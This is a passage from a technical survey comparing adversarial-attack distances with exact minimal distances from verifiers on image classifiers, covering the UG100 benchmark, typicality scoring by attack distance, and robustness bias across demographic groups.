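Both ℓ∞ searches finished for 35 of the image-target pairs, which allows a fair comparison of the two networks.

| | Ordinary | Adversarially trained | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean attack distance | 0.042 | 0.180 | 4.3 |
| Mean proven distance | 0.039 | 0.165 | 4.2 |

The attack and the proofs give almost the same ratio between the two networks' mean distances, and rounding in the published means could account for the difference. The proven minima were on average 12.3% shorter than the attack's distances on the ordinary network and 11.2% shorter on the other, so the errors nearly cancel when one mean is divided by the other. Carlini and colleagues describe the change as an improvement of 423%, but a distance 4.23 times as long is an increase of 323%. They also took the close match between the ratios as a sign that the training had not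 overfitted to one kind of attack, since overfitting would have made the network look much stronger against attacks than it really was.

The attack would have ranked the two networks in the same order even with much larger errors. If it had overestimated every distance on the ordinary network by 89%, the worst figure for the digit 9, its mean distance there would have been about 0.074. That is less than half of 0.165, the lowest mean any attack could have produced on the adversarially trained network.

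In 7 of the 35 cases, however, adversarial training shortened the minimal distance, by 12.8% on average. That difference is about as large as the attack's typical error, so someone using only the attack could easily miss it.

Model comparisons are less reliable when the models are closer in robustness. Weng and colleagues also compared Carlini-Wagner ℓ∞ distances with Reluplex on two MNIST networks with 20 units per layer. They averaged the distances over 100 images for each of three target classes: the runner-up, a random class and the least likely.

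| Target | Two layers: attack | Two layers: proven | Three layers: attack | Three layers: proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runner-up | 0.0438 | 0.0415 | 0.0479 | 0.0423 |
| Random | 0.0806 | 0.0777 | 0.0811 | 0.0682 |
| Least likely | 0.1224 | 0.1171 | 0.1121 | 0.1045 |

With random targets, the attack made the three-layer network look very slightly more robust than the two-layer network, but the proofs show that the two-layer network is 14% more robust. The attack's mean distance was 4% to 6% too high on the two-layer network and 7% to 19% too high on the three-layer network, so the errors did not cancel when comparing the networks. With the other two kinds of target, the attack ranked the networks correctly, although for the runner-up class it gave a difference of 9% instead of 2%.

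Reluplex took between 38 seconds and 6 minutes per image on the two-layer network, and between 4.7 and 12.6 hours on the three-layer network, which had just 20 more units. Larger samples required faster solvers, such as the mixed-integer solver in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017), which found exact distances on the same two networks 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex.

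## The 2023 comparison of seven attacks with exact distances

The 2017 study covered only ten images. Marro and Lombardi (2023) computed exact ℓ∞ distances for about 2,250 test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, on nine small networks per dataset, and compared them with the results of seven attacks. They had released all the distances a year earlier in a public dataset, UG100 (Marro and Lombardi, 2022).

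### How MIPVerify finds an exact distance

The exact distances come from MIPVerify, the solver that *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* introduced. A mixed-integer program is an optimisation problem in which the constraints are linear and some variables must be whole numbers. In a network, only the ReLUs need whole-number variables.

Suppose a ReLU has input x and output y, and x always lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. MIPVerify gives the unit a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and adds four inequalities:

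y ≥ 0, y ≥ x, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ x − l·(1 − a).

If a is 0, the first and third inequalities force y to be 0. If a is 1, the second and fourth force y to equal x. The inequalities therefore describe the ReLU exactly.

The solver can then minimise the distance directly, whereas Reluplex needed a binary search. The one-pixel example used for Reluplex, with the margin 1 − max(0, d) − 2·max(0, −d), has two ReLUs and so four settings of the switches. If both are on or both are off, d must be 0 and the margin is 1, so neither setting gives an adversarial example. The margin reaches zero at d = 1 if only the first is on and at d = −0.5 if only the second is on, so the minimal distance is 0.5.

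For a real network, the solver first allows every switch to take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a linear problem whose minimum is never above the true minimum. It then fixes the switches one by one at 0 or 1, and discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the distance to the closest adversarial example found so far.

Many ReLUs need no switch because they stay on, or stay off, for every image within the distance being searched. MIPVerify looks for these units with a fast, rough calculation of l and u, and solves a linear program for tighter bounds only when the rough ones can't rule out a unit changing state.

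Running time depends much more on the number of undecided units than on the size of the network. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* compared two MNIST networks of identical design, each with 4,804 ReLUs. The network with an average of 121 undecided units per image took 3.5 seconds, and the one with 546 took 136 seconds. In the worst case, running time grows exponentially with the number of undecided units, as *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out.

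### Eighteen networks and their missing images

Marro and Lombardi used three small network designs per dataset, with between about 2,000 and 80,000 parameters. They trained each design in three ways: ordinary training, adversarial training with PGD, and adversarial training with pruning and a penalty on undecided ReLUs, which make the solver's problem easier. Finding designs that were reasonably accurate and solvable took about four months. The networks were 84% to 96% accurate on MNIST but only 32% to 56% on CIFAR-10.

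The seven attacks were Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool, PGD, BIM, fast gradient sign, Brendel & Bethge, and uniform random noise. For the attacks that need a budget, Marro and Lombardi lowered ε in steps, then ran a 20-step binary search. They also modified attacks where necessary to return the closest adversarial example found. They ran every attack at a "strong" setting, which they had tuned by hand for about three months, and at a "balanced" setting that required less computation.

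MIPVerify had up to two hours per image in its main run. Marro and Lombardi excluded the 12% of cases on MNIST and 16% on CIFAR-10 where it could not close the gap between its lower and upper bounds. They excluded no images for one CIFAR-10 design under any training method, but 44% for another under ordinary training.

These gaps probably make the attacks look a little better than they are. MIPVerify searches within the smallest distance the attacks found, plus some allowance. If the attacks did badly on an image, that region is larger, so more ReLUs are undecided and the solver is more likely to run out of time.

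Errors in the solver's arithmetic are a smaller concern. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) describes networks with hidden backdoors that depend on the details of floating-point arithmetic, and MIPVerify wrongly certified 97% robust accuracy on some of them. But those networks were built to deceive a verifier. In UG100, no attack in the pool found a distance below the solver's minimum, which is consistent with the minima being correct.

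### One attack or a pool of seven

For each image, an attack pool's result is the smallest distance found by any of its attacks. The table gives the results at the strong setting, averaged over the nine networks for each dataset.

| Attack | MNIST: overestimate | MNIST: R² | CIFAR-10: overestimate | CIFAR-10: R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 11.0% | 0.975 | 19.4% | 0.952 |
| BIM | 10.9% | 0.966 | 20.0% | 0.934 |
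| Carlini-Wagner | 17.5% | 0.910 | 10.7% | 0.926 |
| Brendel & Bethge | 18.5% | 0.812 | 509% | 0.174 |
| DeepFool | 21.6% | 0.923 | 6.1% | 0.989 |
| Fast gradient sign | 44.4% | 0.761 | 31.8% | 0.847 |
| Uniform noise | 414% | 0.623 | 1,207% | 0.910 |
| Pool of all seven | 4.1% | 0.992 | 2.2% | 0.997 |

(BIM's CIFAR-10 figures cover only the 92% of images on which it succeeded.)

On CIFAR-10, DeepFool comes closest to the exact distances and is the most predictable attack, but on MNIST four other attacks find smaller distances on average.

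The attack whose distances are closer to the exact ones is also not always the more predictable one. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner has a smaller overestimate than DeepFool but a lower R². On CIFAR-10, its overestimate is little more than half of PGD's, but its R² is again lower. In both comparisons, Carlini-Wagner is better for finding small adversarial perturbations, while the other attack is better for telling which images are more fragile.

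Uniform noise is the extreme case. On CIFAR-10 its distances are about 13 times too large, but its R² is almost the same as that of Carlini-Wagner. A possible explanation comes from linear classifiers, where the minimal ℓ∞ distance is the margin divided by the ℓ1 norm of the weights, and the noise level needed to change the prediction is roughly proportional to the margin divided by their ℓ2 norm. If the ratio of the two norms is similar for all images, the noise distances are a roughly constant multiple of the true ones.

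The Brendel & Bethge attack did far worse on CIFAR-10 with more computation. Its overestimate rose from 51% at the balanced setting to 509% at the strong one, and R² fell from 0.615 to 0.174. The step size is probably the cause, because the strong setting allowed 25 times as many steps but made the initial step size 100 times smaller. Even if the step size never shrank further, the longer run could cover only a quarter of the distance, and this attack starts far from the original image.

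More computation shortened the distances Carlini-Wagner found but didn't make them much more predictable. On CIFAR-10, the overestimate fell from 17.4% to 10.7%, while R² rose only from 0.923 to 0.926. PGD on MNIST improved on both measures, with R² rising from 0.905 to 0.975. Marro and Lombardi conjecture that more computation doesn't necessarily improve predictability, and say the conjecture needs more testing.

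The pool is better than any of its members because they fail on different images. On MNIST, for example, Brendel & Bethge came within 1/255 of the true distance for 59% of images, more than any other attack, but its low R² suggests that it was sometimes far off. The pool keeps its good results and discards the failures. Without Brendel & Bethge, the pool's overestimate on MNIST rises from 4.1% to 6.8%. Removing fast gradient sign and uniform noise makes almost no difference.

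The pool of attacks at the balanced setting, which took about eight hours on a desktop computer, did nearly as well as the pool that used more computation. It overestimated the exact distances by 4.7% on MNIST and 2.0% on CIFAR-10, with R² of 0.990 and 0.998 respectively.

The strong pool's overestimate varied between networks, from 0.3% on one CIFAR-10 network to 8.8% on an adversarially trained MNIST network. In all six designs it was larger after adversarial training than after ordinary training, so the pool slightly exaggerates the benefit of adversarial training. It inflates the ratio between the two networks' mean distances by only about 1% to 4%, which is too little to matter unless those distances are nearly equal.

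### How many pairs are in the wrong order

It is hard to tell from an R² of 0.91 how good a ranking is. If the attack distances and minimal distances have a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of pairs that the attack puts in the wrong order is

arccos(r)/π, where r is the square root of R².

Two randomly chosen images are in the wrong order if the difference between their minimal distances and the difference between their attack distances have opposite signs. Under the normal assumption, these differences behave like the projections of a randomly pointing arrow onto two directions separated by an angle θ, where cos θ = r. The projections have opposite signs when the arrow points into either of two wedges, each of angle θ. The wedges cover 2θ of the full circle of 2π, so the share of pairs in the wrong order is θ/π.

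Here is what the formula gives for the average R² values in the previous table.

| Attack | MNIST: pairs in the wrong order | CIFAR-10: pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 9.7% | 8.8% |
| DeepFool | 9.0% | 3.3% |
| PGD | 5.1% | 7.0% |
| Pool of all seven | 2.9% | 1.7% |

An R² of 0.91 means that about one pair in ten is reversed, and an R² of 0.99 means about one in thirty. Guessing would get 50% of pairs wrong, so even Carlini-Wagner alone gives a lot of information about the order. With 1,000 images, which form 499,500 pairs, roughly 48,000 pairs would be reversed at an R² of 0.91 and 16,000 at 0.99.

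The assumption of a normal distribution is doubtful. In *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*, Bosman, Berger and colleagues (2025) measured nearly exact distances on 12 fully connected MNIST networks. On 11 of them, the distances fitted a log-normal distribution, which has many small values and a long tail of large ones. The tail can raise R² even when the small values are ranked no more accurately.

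How much this matters depends on the errors. Suppose the distances are log-normal, with about two-thirds of them within a factor of 1.65 of the median, and R² is 0.91. If the attack's errors grow in proportion to the distance, about 9% of pairs are in the wrong order. If the errors have the same absolute spread at every distance, about 12% are, because the small distances are close together and easily swapped. The formula's 9.7% is a reasonable estimate for errors like these, but not a measurement. Rank correlations computed directly from UG100 would be better evidence, but Marro and Lombardi's paper doesn't report them.

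The percentages also compare each attack with the exact distances, not with another attack. On MNIST, Carlini-Wagner reverses 9.7% of pairs and DeepFool 9.0%. They could disagree with each other on less than 1% of pairs if they mostly reverse the same ones, or on almost 19% if they never reverse the same one. Under the normal assumption, attacks with independent errors would disagree on about 13%, so two attacks can disagree with each other more often than either is wrong.

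### Correcting a steady overestimate

Marro and Lombardi focus more on checking single predictions than on ranking images. They propose a defence called Counter-Attack, which runs an attack on each input and flags the input if the attack finds a change of size ε or less that alters the prediction. A fragile input can go unflagged if the attack overestimates the distance, so they suggest fitting a line that estimates the minimal distance from the attack distance, and using that estimate instead.

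The fit removes the average overestimate but not the errors on individual images. The standard deviation of these errors is √(1 − R²) times that of the minimal distances, which is 30% for Carlini-Wagner on MNIST and 9% for the pool. The correction also leaves the ranking unchanged, so it can't fix any of the reversed pairs.

A distance that the true value rarely falls below is more useful for a safety check. Marro and Lombardi obtained one by quantile regression, which fits a line so that a chosen share of the true distances lies under it. They fitted lines for 1%, 50% and 99% on four-fifths of the images from each network and tested them on the remaining fifth. They repeated this until each fifth had been used for testing.

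The cautious 1% line worked well. With the strong pool, between 0.9% and 1.2% of the held-out distances fell below it, depending on the network. With the balanced pool, the share was at most 4.1%.

The 99% line was less reliable. On one adversarially trained MNIST network, only about 90% of the true distances fell below it. This is probably less serious than it sounds, because a tiny shift in the fitted line can move many images across it. The true distance can't exceed the attack distance, and the pool's attack distances on this network were only 2.5% too high on average, so many images must lie very close to the limit where the two are equal. The 99% line also isn't needed as an upper bound, since the uncorrected attack distance is guaranteed to be one.

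A more serious obstacle is that each line was fitted and tested on the same network. If we divided all distances by 1.015, the correction for the MNIST network where the strong pool's distances were 1.5% too high, then distances on the network where they were 8.8% too high would still be about 7% too high. Fitting a separate line for each network requires exact distances, and anyone who can compute those for many images has less need of the attack. The correction could still save time when someone has to check many inputs on a small network. For a large network, there are no exact distances to fit the line to, and Marro and Lombardi warn that their results may not hold for other data or defended models.

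### Exact results on larger networks

Solvers can handle much larger networks if they only have to determine whether an adversarial example exists within a small, fixed budget. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* tested a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 ReLUs at a budget of 8/255, and the solver ran out of time on 0.31% of images. The network had been trained to make this check easier, and it classified only 27% of unaltered test images correctly.

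The same experiments give another check on PGD. For one MNIST design, trained separately for each budget, the solver determined whether each test image could be misclassified within the budget. At a budget of 0.1, the network misclassified 4.38% of images under the worst possible change, and PGD found 4.11%. At 0.4, the true figure was 48.98%, and PGD found 39.22%. PGD was far more likely to miss an image whose minimal distance was close to the budget. An attack that modestly overestimates distances would be expected to miss such images, because even a slight overestimate can exceed the budget.

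Finding the distance itself is harder, because the solver may have to search a larger region and has to give an answer at more than one budget. To find it, Bosman and colleagues ran a verifier at several budgets in parallel. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, a set of traffic-sign photographs, this took too much computation to give dependable distributions of distances, even with a verifier that had won three annual competitions. They add that current verifiers do not scale to state-of-the-art networks, which can have billions of parameters.

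UG100 therefore remains unusual in having both exact distances and the results of several attacks for the same images. Marro and Lombardi offered it as a benchmark for new attacks and as data for studying when attacks come close to the minimum, but it seems to have had little use since.

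## Scoring images as typical or atypical by attack distance

Some researchers use attack distances to sort a dataset's images from most to least typical. They reason that it should take a larger change to alter the prediction for a clear, ordinary "3" than for a smudged "3" that looks like an 8. Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot (2019) ranked the images of four datasets this way with the Carlini-Wagner attack in *Distribution Density, Tails, and Outliers in Machine Learning*. Because the ranking is itself the result, putting two images in the wrong order does more harm than it would if the distances were only averaged.

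### From counting steps to measuring length

*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015), which introduced the JSMA attack, proposed an early score for single images. JSMA computes a saliency map, which rates each pixel by how much changing it helps to reach the target class. The paper's "adversarial distance" is one minus the share of positive ratings, so an image with 196 positive ratings out of 784 gets 0.75. The score needs only the map from the attack's first iteration, and the paper reports that it was accurate enough to predict which images were hard to attack. But it isn't a distance in any norm, so an image with one useful pixel would score 0.999 even if changing that pixel were enough to fool the model.

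Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, ran an iterated fast gradient sign attack in ℓ∞ on ResNet-101, an ImageNet classifier, and counted the steps until the prediction changed. They used at most ten steps of size 0.001. They called images that the network still classified correctly after ten steps "prototypes" of their class, and images that it misclassified after one step "criticisms".

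This count can only be a number from 1 to 10 or "more than 10", so at least about 9% of all pairs of images are ties, however the scores are distributed. The attack cut the network's accuracy from 77.31% to 7.96%, so roughly a tenth of the correctly classified images were still classified correctly after all ten steps and share the top score. A coarse count was good enough for Stock and Cisse, who needed only the two extremes to look for biases. Among ImageNet's training images of basketball, 53% showed at least one Black person and 55% at least one white person. Among the prototypes, 78% showed at least one Black person and 44% at least one white person. Among the criticisms, the figures were about 20% and 90%.

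Carlini and colleagues replaced the count with the ℓ2 length of the smallest change that the Carlini-Wagner attack finds. They say this generally measures the distance to the decision boundary more accurately but is on average 10 to 100 times slower. That slowdown is small for this attack. Ten steps take about ten gradients, so a score 100 times slower would take about 1,000, whereas the Carlini-Wagner runs that Rony and colleagues timed on ImageNet took about 21,000. The 2019 study either used much shorter runs or compared them with a longer step-counting attack.

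The two scores can rank images differently because they use different norms and stopping points, and because the step count also depends on the attack's path. Carlini and colleagues don't report how often the two scores order a pair of images differently.

### Four scores that use no attack

They did compare attack distance with four other ways to tell how well an image represents its dataset:

- *Holdout retraining* trains a model, continues the training on separate data, and measures how much the model's output for the image changes. The output for a typical image should change little.
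- *Ensemble agreement* trains many models of different sizes on different parts of the data and measures how far their outputs for the image differ.
- *Confidence* is the highest class probability, averaged over a similar set of models.
- *Private training* uses differential privacy, which adds noise during training so that no single image has much influence on the model. The score is the strongest privacy setting at which models still classify the image reliably.

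The comparison covered MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. Carlini and colleagues found strong correlations between the five scores overall. The strongest was between ensemble agreement and confidence, which is unsurprising because both summarise the outputs of similar sets of models.

On the three smaller datasets, attack distance correlated very strongly with holdout retraining. Carlini and colleagues suggest that both measure the distance to the decision boundary, the attack by moving the image and retraining by moving the boundary. If retraining shifts the boundary by 0.3, an image 0.2 away may end up on the other side, while an image 2.0 away is still far from it. They propose using holdout retraining instead of attack distance for tasks such as language modelling, where adversarial examples are hard to define.

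Attack distance matched ensemble agreement and confidence best on ImageNet. Carlini and colleagues think this is because ImageNet is a harder task, so the model's confidence varies more and predicts the distance better. On MNIST, models have a confidence of at least 0.999 on most images, including some with the wrong label.

They also used the attack-distance order to choose training data. With only 5,000 MNIST images, training on the least typical ones gave the best accuracy, nearly 99%. On CIFAR-10, the best group of 5,000 started at the 60th percentile of typicality and gave 77%. If the attack swaps two neighbouring images in the order, it hardly matters for groups this large, but it matters much more to someone inspecting the ten least typical images in a class.

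### The digit 1

The scores also disagree in places, most clearly on the digit 1 in MNIST. Models classify 1s with extremely high confidence, but the attack needs only a small change to alter the predicted class. This can happen when the margin is large but falls steeply as the image changes, which puts the boundary close to the image.

Ranking all MNIST images by attack distance therefore partly sorts them by class, and an ordinary 1 can be ranked among the outliers. Ranking each class separately avoids this.

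In *Identifying Adversarially Attackable and Robust Samples*, Raina and Gales (2023) tested how well confidence predicts attack distance for a network trained on CIFAR-100. They scored predictors by F1, which combines the share of flagged images that belong to the target group with the share of the target group that is flagged, and has a maximum of 1. For finding images with a distance below 0.05, the network's own confidence scored 0.845, close to the 0.874 of a detector trained on other networks' attack distances. For finding images with a distance above 0.39, confidence scored only 0.134, against 0.385 for the detector. On CIFAR-10, confidence was better than the detector at finding distant images, scoring 0.501 against 0.435, so the better predictor for these images depended on the dataset.

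### Do different attacks give the same order?

The 2019 study measured its distances with only one attack, Carlini-Wagner. Its correlations show that several quite different scores partly measure the same thing, but not that PGD or DeepFool would have ranked the images the same way. Even if the distances from two attacks each had a correlation of 0.8 with holdout retraining, their correlation with each other could be as low as 0.28.

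Raina and Gales used several attacks to measure the smallest successful perturbation for each image, then computed Spearman rank correlations between the fast gradient sign distances and those from each other attack.

| Compared with fast gradient sign | CIFAR-10: VGG | CIFAR-10: ResNeXt | CIFAR-10: DenseNet | CIFAR-100: VGG | CIFAR-100: ResNeXt | CIFAR-100: DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
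| Carlini-Wagner | 0.869 | 0.820 | 0.945 | 0.928 | 0.919 | 0.910 |
| PGD (8 steps) | 0.840 | 0.849 | 0.951 | 0.947 | 0.900 | 0.911 |
| BIM | 0.871 | 0.866 | 0.950 | 0.946 | 0.914 | 0.921 |
| L-BFGS | 0.845 | 0.825 | 0.938 | 0.936 | 0.907 | 0.928 |

On CIFAR-10, the choice of network makes more difference than the choice of attack. Surprisingly, Carlini-Wagner agrees with fast gradient sign about as well as PGD does, even though PGD is much more similar to it. Raina and Gales measure the size of a change in ℓ∞ and don't state which version of Carlini-Wagner they ran, so a difference in norm may account for some of the disagreement.

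They call these correlations extremely high and are too optimistic in concluding that, with adjusted thresholds, different attacks would label the same images as fragile or robust. If the distances had a joint normal distribution (after rescaling, if necessary), two attacks would order about 10% of pairs differently at a rank correlation of 0.945, and about 19% at 0.820. Disagreement is greater at the extremes. Of the 10% of images that are most fragile under one attack, about 78% would also be among the most fragile 10% under the other at a correlation of 0.945, and only about 60% at 0.820.

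Every comparison in the table involves fast gradient sign, the crudest of the attacks. The correlation between Carlini-Wagner and PGD is missing, and the table doesn't determine it. If two attacks have rank correlations r₁ and r₂ with a third on the same images, their correlation with each other is at least

r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²)).

For ResNeXt on CIFAR-10, this gives a minimum of 0.39, and the corresponding maximum is almost 1. For DenseNet the minimum is 0.80.

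*Adversarial alignment* (2023) compares Carlini-Wagner with PGD, both in ℓ2, and reports a rank correlation of 0.71. But it seems to rank 100 networks by how large a change they tolerate on 100 images, rather than ranking the images themselves. Work on typicality and example difficulty up to 2026 appears to contain no direct rank correlation between the two attacks for individual images, though anyone could compute one from the distances in UG100.

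### Other measures of difficulty

Later researchers have mostly measured how hard an image is for a model without using attack distance. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training*, averaged each CIFAR-10 image's loss over a whole training run and converted the averages to ranks between 0 and 1. When they trained networks on PGD examples and on fast gradient sign examples, an image's rank differed by 0.168 on average between the two. Repeating the same kind of training gave differences of about 0.085, so the choice of attack roughly doubled the disagreement. (They give 0.375 as the expected difference between two random rankings, but for independent rankings it is one third.)

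The training attack also changes the network, so this still does not compare two attacks on one model. Fast gradient sign training gave nearly the same order as training on unaltered images, differing by only 0.061.

In *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?*, Kozal, Wasilewski and colleagues (2025) tested whether attack distance can identify images that a network has memorised. Their memorisation score is the probability a network gives an image's correct label when trained with that image, minus the probability when trained without it. They computed this score for 150 CIFAR-100 images and compared it with several measures that take less compute, including the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 distance and an ℓ∞ distance from LASS. LASS is an attack designed to explore the area around an image rather than find the smallest change.

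Both distances had much weaker correlations with memorisation than the best of the measures that take less computation, which compares networks trained on random halves of the data. Even that measure had a Kendall correlation of 0.50, so it puts a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order if there are no ties. Some of the error comes from the memorisation scores themselves, since Kozal and colleagues trained only one network without each image. They didn't compare the two attack distances with each other.

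For their own method they chose a different measure, the point in training from which the network always classifies an image correctly. Carlini and colleagues had rejected a very similar score because it ranked images differently on different architectures. They report that attack distance and their other four scores gave broadly the same results across architectures.

### Typical images and visible changes

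Carlini and colleagues tested whether their scores match human judgement by having 400 people recruited online assess over 100,000 images from MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. Each person saw grids of nine random images from one class and picked either the best or the worst example of that class. The picks correlated with all five scores. For MNIST, 25% of the "worst" picks were among the 10% of images with the shortest attack distances.

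Random picking would put 10% of picks in the tenth of images with the shortest attack distances. If people always picked the image with the shortest attack distance in the grid, about 61% of picks would be in that tenth, because a grid of nine random images contains at least one image from it 61% of the time. People's picks therefore match attack distance, but only loosely. When 50 people saw identical grids, agreement was 80% on the worst image and only 27% on the best, so human judgement is a much better test of the atypical end of the ranking than of the typical end.

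Stock and Cisse tested their step count by showing people six images from each of six classes and asking them to assign a new image to the right class. People succeeded 57% of the time when each class was represented by three prototypes and three criticisms, and 50% of the time when the images were chosen at random. With 1,600 answers spread over seven conditions, this gap is about 1.6 standard errors and could be due to chance. Adding criticisms helped only when the step count was used to select images, and people did slightly worse with the two other selection methods, although Stock and Cisse write that adding criticisms always helped.

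Another of their tests suggests one reason some images are easy to attack. They showed people images that the attack had pushed into a new class, and for 22% of these, at least four out of five people accepted the new label. For example, the network's label for a picture of a jeep with a red cross on it changed to "ambulance". A short attack distance can mean that the picture fits two labels, so the network's new answer isn't clearly a mistake.

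All this concerns which images people find typical or what they see in them, not how visible a change is. The ℓ2 or ℓ∞ size of a change often doesn't match its visibility, as simple cases show. Suppose a handwritten 1 is a straight white stroke 20 pixels tall on a black background. Moving it sideways by one pixel turns 20 pixels white and 20 black, a change of √40, or about 6.3, in ℓ2. That is more than four times the mean distance of 1.36 at which Carlini and Wagner fooled their MNIST network, yet people would see the same digit. Raina and Gales treat ℓ∞ size as only a stand-in for human perception, so they use two thresholds far apart, 0.05 for fragile images and 0.39 for robust ones.

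People's view of an image also depends on its true class, while attack distance depends on where one model's boundary lies. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (2022) measures difficulty by the distance to the true class boundary. It uses artificial images that a program generates from underlying variables, and runs PGD on those variables until the true label changes. The result is again an upper bound, but it doesn't depend on any classifier. The method requires a program that can compute the correct label of every image it generates, so it can't score ordinary photographs.

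## Comparing the vulnerability of groups with DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner

An attack distance that is unreliable for one image may still be useful when averaged over a class or a demographic group. Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness Through Robustness*, used DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner ℓ2 attack to test whether some groups lie closer to the decision boundary than others, a difference they call *robustness bias*. Images of people in a closer group are more likely to be misclassified after a small change, whether from an attacker or from ordinary noise.

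A classifier can be equally accurate on two groups even if one is more vulnerable to small perturbations. Nanda and colleagues draw a classifier that gets every point right, although 70% of the round points and 30% of the crosses lie within a distance τ of its boundary. A second classifier also gets every point right, but 30% of each kind lie within τ of its boundary.

### The measure

Nanda and colleagues draw two robustness curves for each group, one from DeepFool distances and one from Carlini-Wagner distances. At a threshold τ, each curve shows the share of the group's images that the model classifies correctly and whose attack distance is above τ.

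To reduce each curve to one number, they take the area under it and compare it with the area for all other images:

relative gap = (area for the group − area for the others) / area for the others.

(Their printed formula adds up the other groups' curves, which would make almost every gap negative. Their results have both signs, so they probably pooled or averaged the curves.)

The area under the curve is the group's mean distance, with misclassified images counted as zero. This is because a correctly classified image at distance d counts towards the curve from τ = 0 up to τ = d, adding d to the total, while a misclassified image adds nothing. For example, if a group has three images with distances of 0.2, 0.6 and 1.0 and a fourth that the model misclassifies, the share at τ = 0.5 is 50% and the area is 1.8/4 = 0.45. If the area for the other images is 0.60, the relative gap is −25%.

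This definition depends on accuracy as well as distance. Suppose the correctly classified images in each of two groups have a mean distance of 1.0, but the model classifies 90% of the first group correctly and only 60% of the second. The areas are then 0.9 and 0.6, so the second group has a gap of −33% relative to the first, whichever attack was used to measure the distances. Two attacks can therefore give similar results for a group partly because both results include the same misclassified images.

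A high mean can also hide fragile images. If the smallest adversarial perturbation is 0.1 for half of a group's images and 3.0 for the other half, the group's mean is 1.55, which is higher than that of a group whose images are all at 1.0. But at τ = 0.5, only half of the first group is safe, compared with all of the second.

### Where the two attacks agree

Nanda and colleagues used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with its 100 classes and also with those classes merged into 20 broader ones) and two sets of face photographs, Adience and UTKFace. The face models predict a person's age group, a task the researchers themselves call flawed. The 151 groups are the classes of each dataset, plus gender groups for both face datasets and race groups for UTKFace. The main comparison of the two attacks covers five networks: AlexNet, VGG19, ResNet50, DenseNet121 and SqueezeNet.

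The study also included logistic regression, a linear classifier, because the exact distance from an input to its decision boundary is easy to compute. The table shows how often two measures gave a group's relative gap the same sign.

| Measures compared | Models | Same sign |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner | five networks | 708 of 755 (94%) |
| DeepFool and exact distance | logistic regression | 125 of 151 (83%) |
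| Carlini-Wagner and exact distance | logistic regression | 125 of 151 (83%) |
| Randomised smoothing and exact distance | logistic regression | 101 of 151 (67%) |

On UTKFace, images of Black people and of people aged 40 to 60 were less robust than the rest on every model, as measured by both attacks and by randomised smoothing. Images of Asian people and of children under 15 were more robust. For ages 15 to 25 and over 60, the result varied with the model.

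The attacks gave opposite signs in 47 cases. Nanda and colleagues don't list these cases, and they show the sizes of the gaps only as colours in heat maps. Some of the 47 may be groups with gaps of +1% and −1%, where the disagreement hardly matters. Two attacks that give gaps of −2% and −40%, however, count as agreeing. They report in their conference slides that the agreement in sign is statistically significant (p < 0.001), but this shows only that the attacks agree more often than they would by chance.

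The choice of attack affected the sign of the gaps between groups less than the stage of training did. The second half of training changed the sign of 11% of the gaps measured with DeepFool and 12% of those measured with Carlini-Wagner, about twice as many as switching attacks did.

The 83% agreement with exact distances is harder to interpret. Without pixel limits, DeepFool is exact for a linear classifier apart from its uniform 2% overshoot, so it should have given the right sign for nearly all 151 groups, but it gave the wrong one for 26. One possible reason is that the pixel limits applied to the attacks but not to the exact formula. Another is that the version of DeepFool in Foolbox, the public library Nanda and colleagues used for both attacks, may have tested only some of the rival classes. Whatever the cause, results on a linear model give little information about how well the attacks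 compare groups on deep networks.

The average difference between the exact relative gap and the attack's estimate was 0.17 for DeepFool and 0.19 for Carlini-Wagner, with standard deviations of about 0.26 and 0.24. An error of 0.17 can make a group that is 10% farther from the boundary look 7% closer.

### When averaging removes errors

Attack distances are never too short, so the errors in a group's mean cannot cancel to zero. As the group grows, they settle at the attack's average overestimate for that group. If this is the same percentage in both groups, it drops out when one mean is divided by the other. In general,

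1 + measured gap = (1 + true gap) × (1 + η₁)/(1 + η₂),

where η₁ is the overestimate of the group's mean and η₂ that of the others' mean. With η₁ = η₂, the measured gap is correct even if the attack overestimates everything by 50%.

Averaging reduces the part of the error that varies randomly from image to image. If that part has a standard deviation of 20%, the standard deviation of the mean is 2% over 100 similar images and about 0.6% over 1,000. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test images per class, so the sign of a 1% gap between two of its classes would be little better than a guess.

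Averaging doesn't help when the attack fails more often on one group. Here is an invented example with 100 images in each group, all classified correctly.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal distance of every image | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Images for which the attack returns 1.0 | 90 | 60 |
| Images for which the attack returns 1.5 | 10 | 40 |
| Mean attack distance | 1.05 | 1.20 |
| Share with attack distance above τ = 1.2 | 10% | 40% |

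The two groups are equally vulnerable, but B looks 14% more robust by the mean and four times as likely to be safe at τ = 1.2. Testing a million images from each group would give the same result. The error can also make a more vulnerable group look more robust. If B's minimal distances were all 0.9 and the attack failed in the same proportion, B's mean attack distance would be 1.08, still above A's 1.05.

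When an attack finds no adversarial example for some images, a group's mean distance depends on how the researcher counts those failures. Suppose the smallest adversarial perturbation has size 1.0 for 60 images in a group and 2.0 for the other 40, and the attack fails on those 40. Leaving them out gives a mean of 1.0 instead of 1.4, so the group looks more vulnerable than it is. Counting each failure as a very large distance makes the group look more robust than it is.

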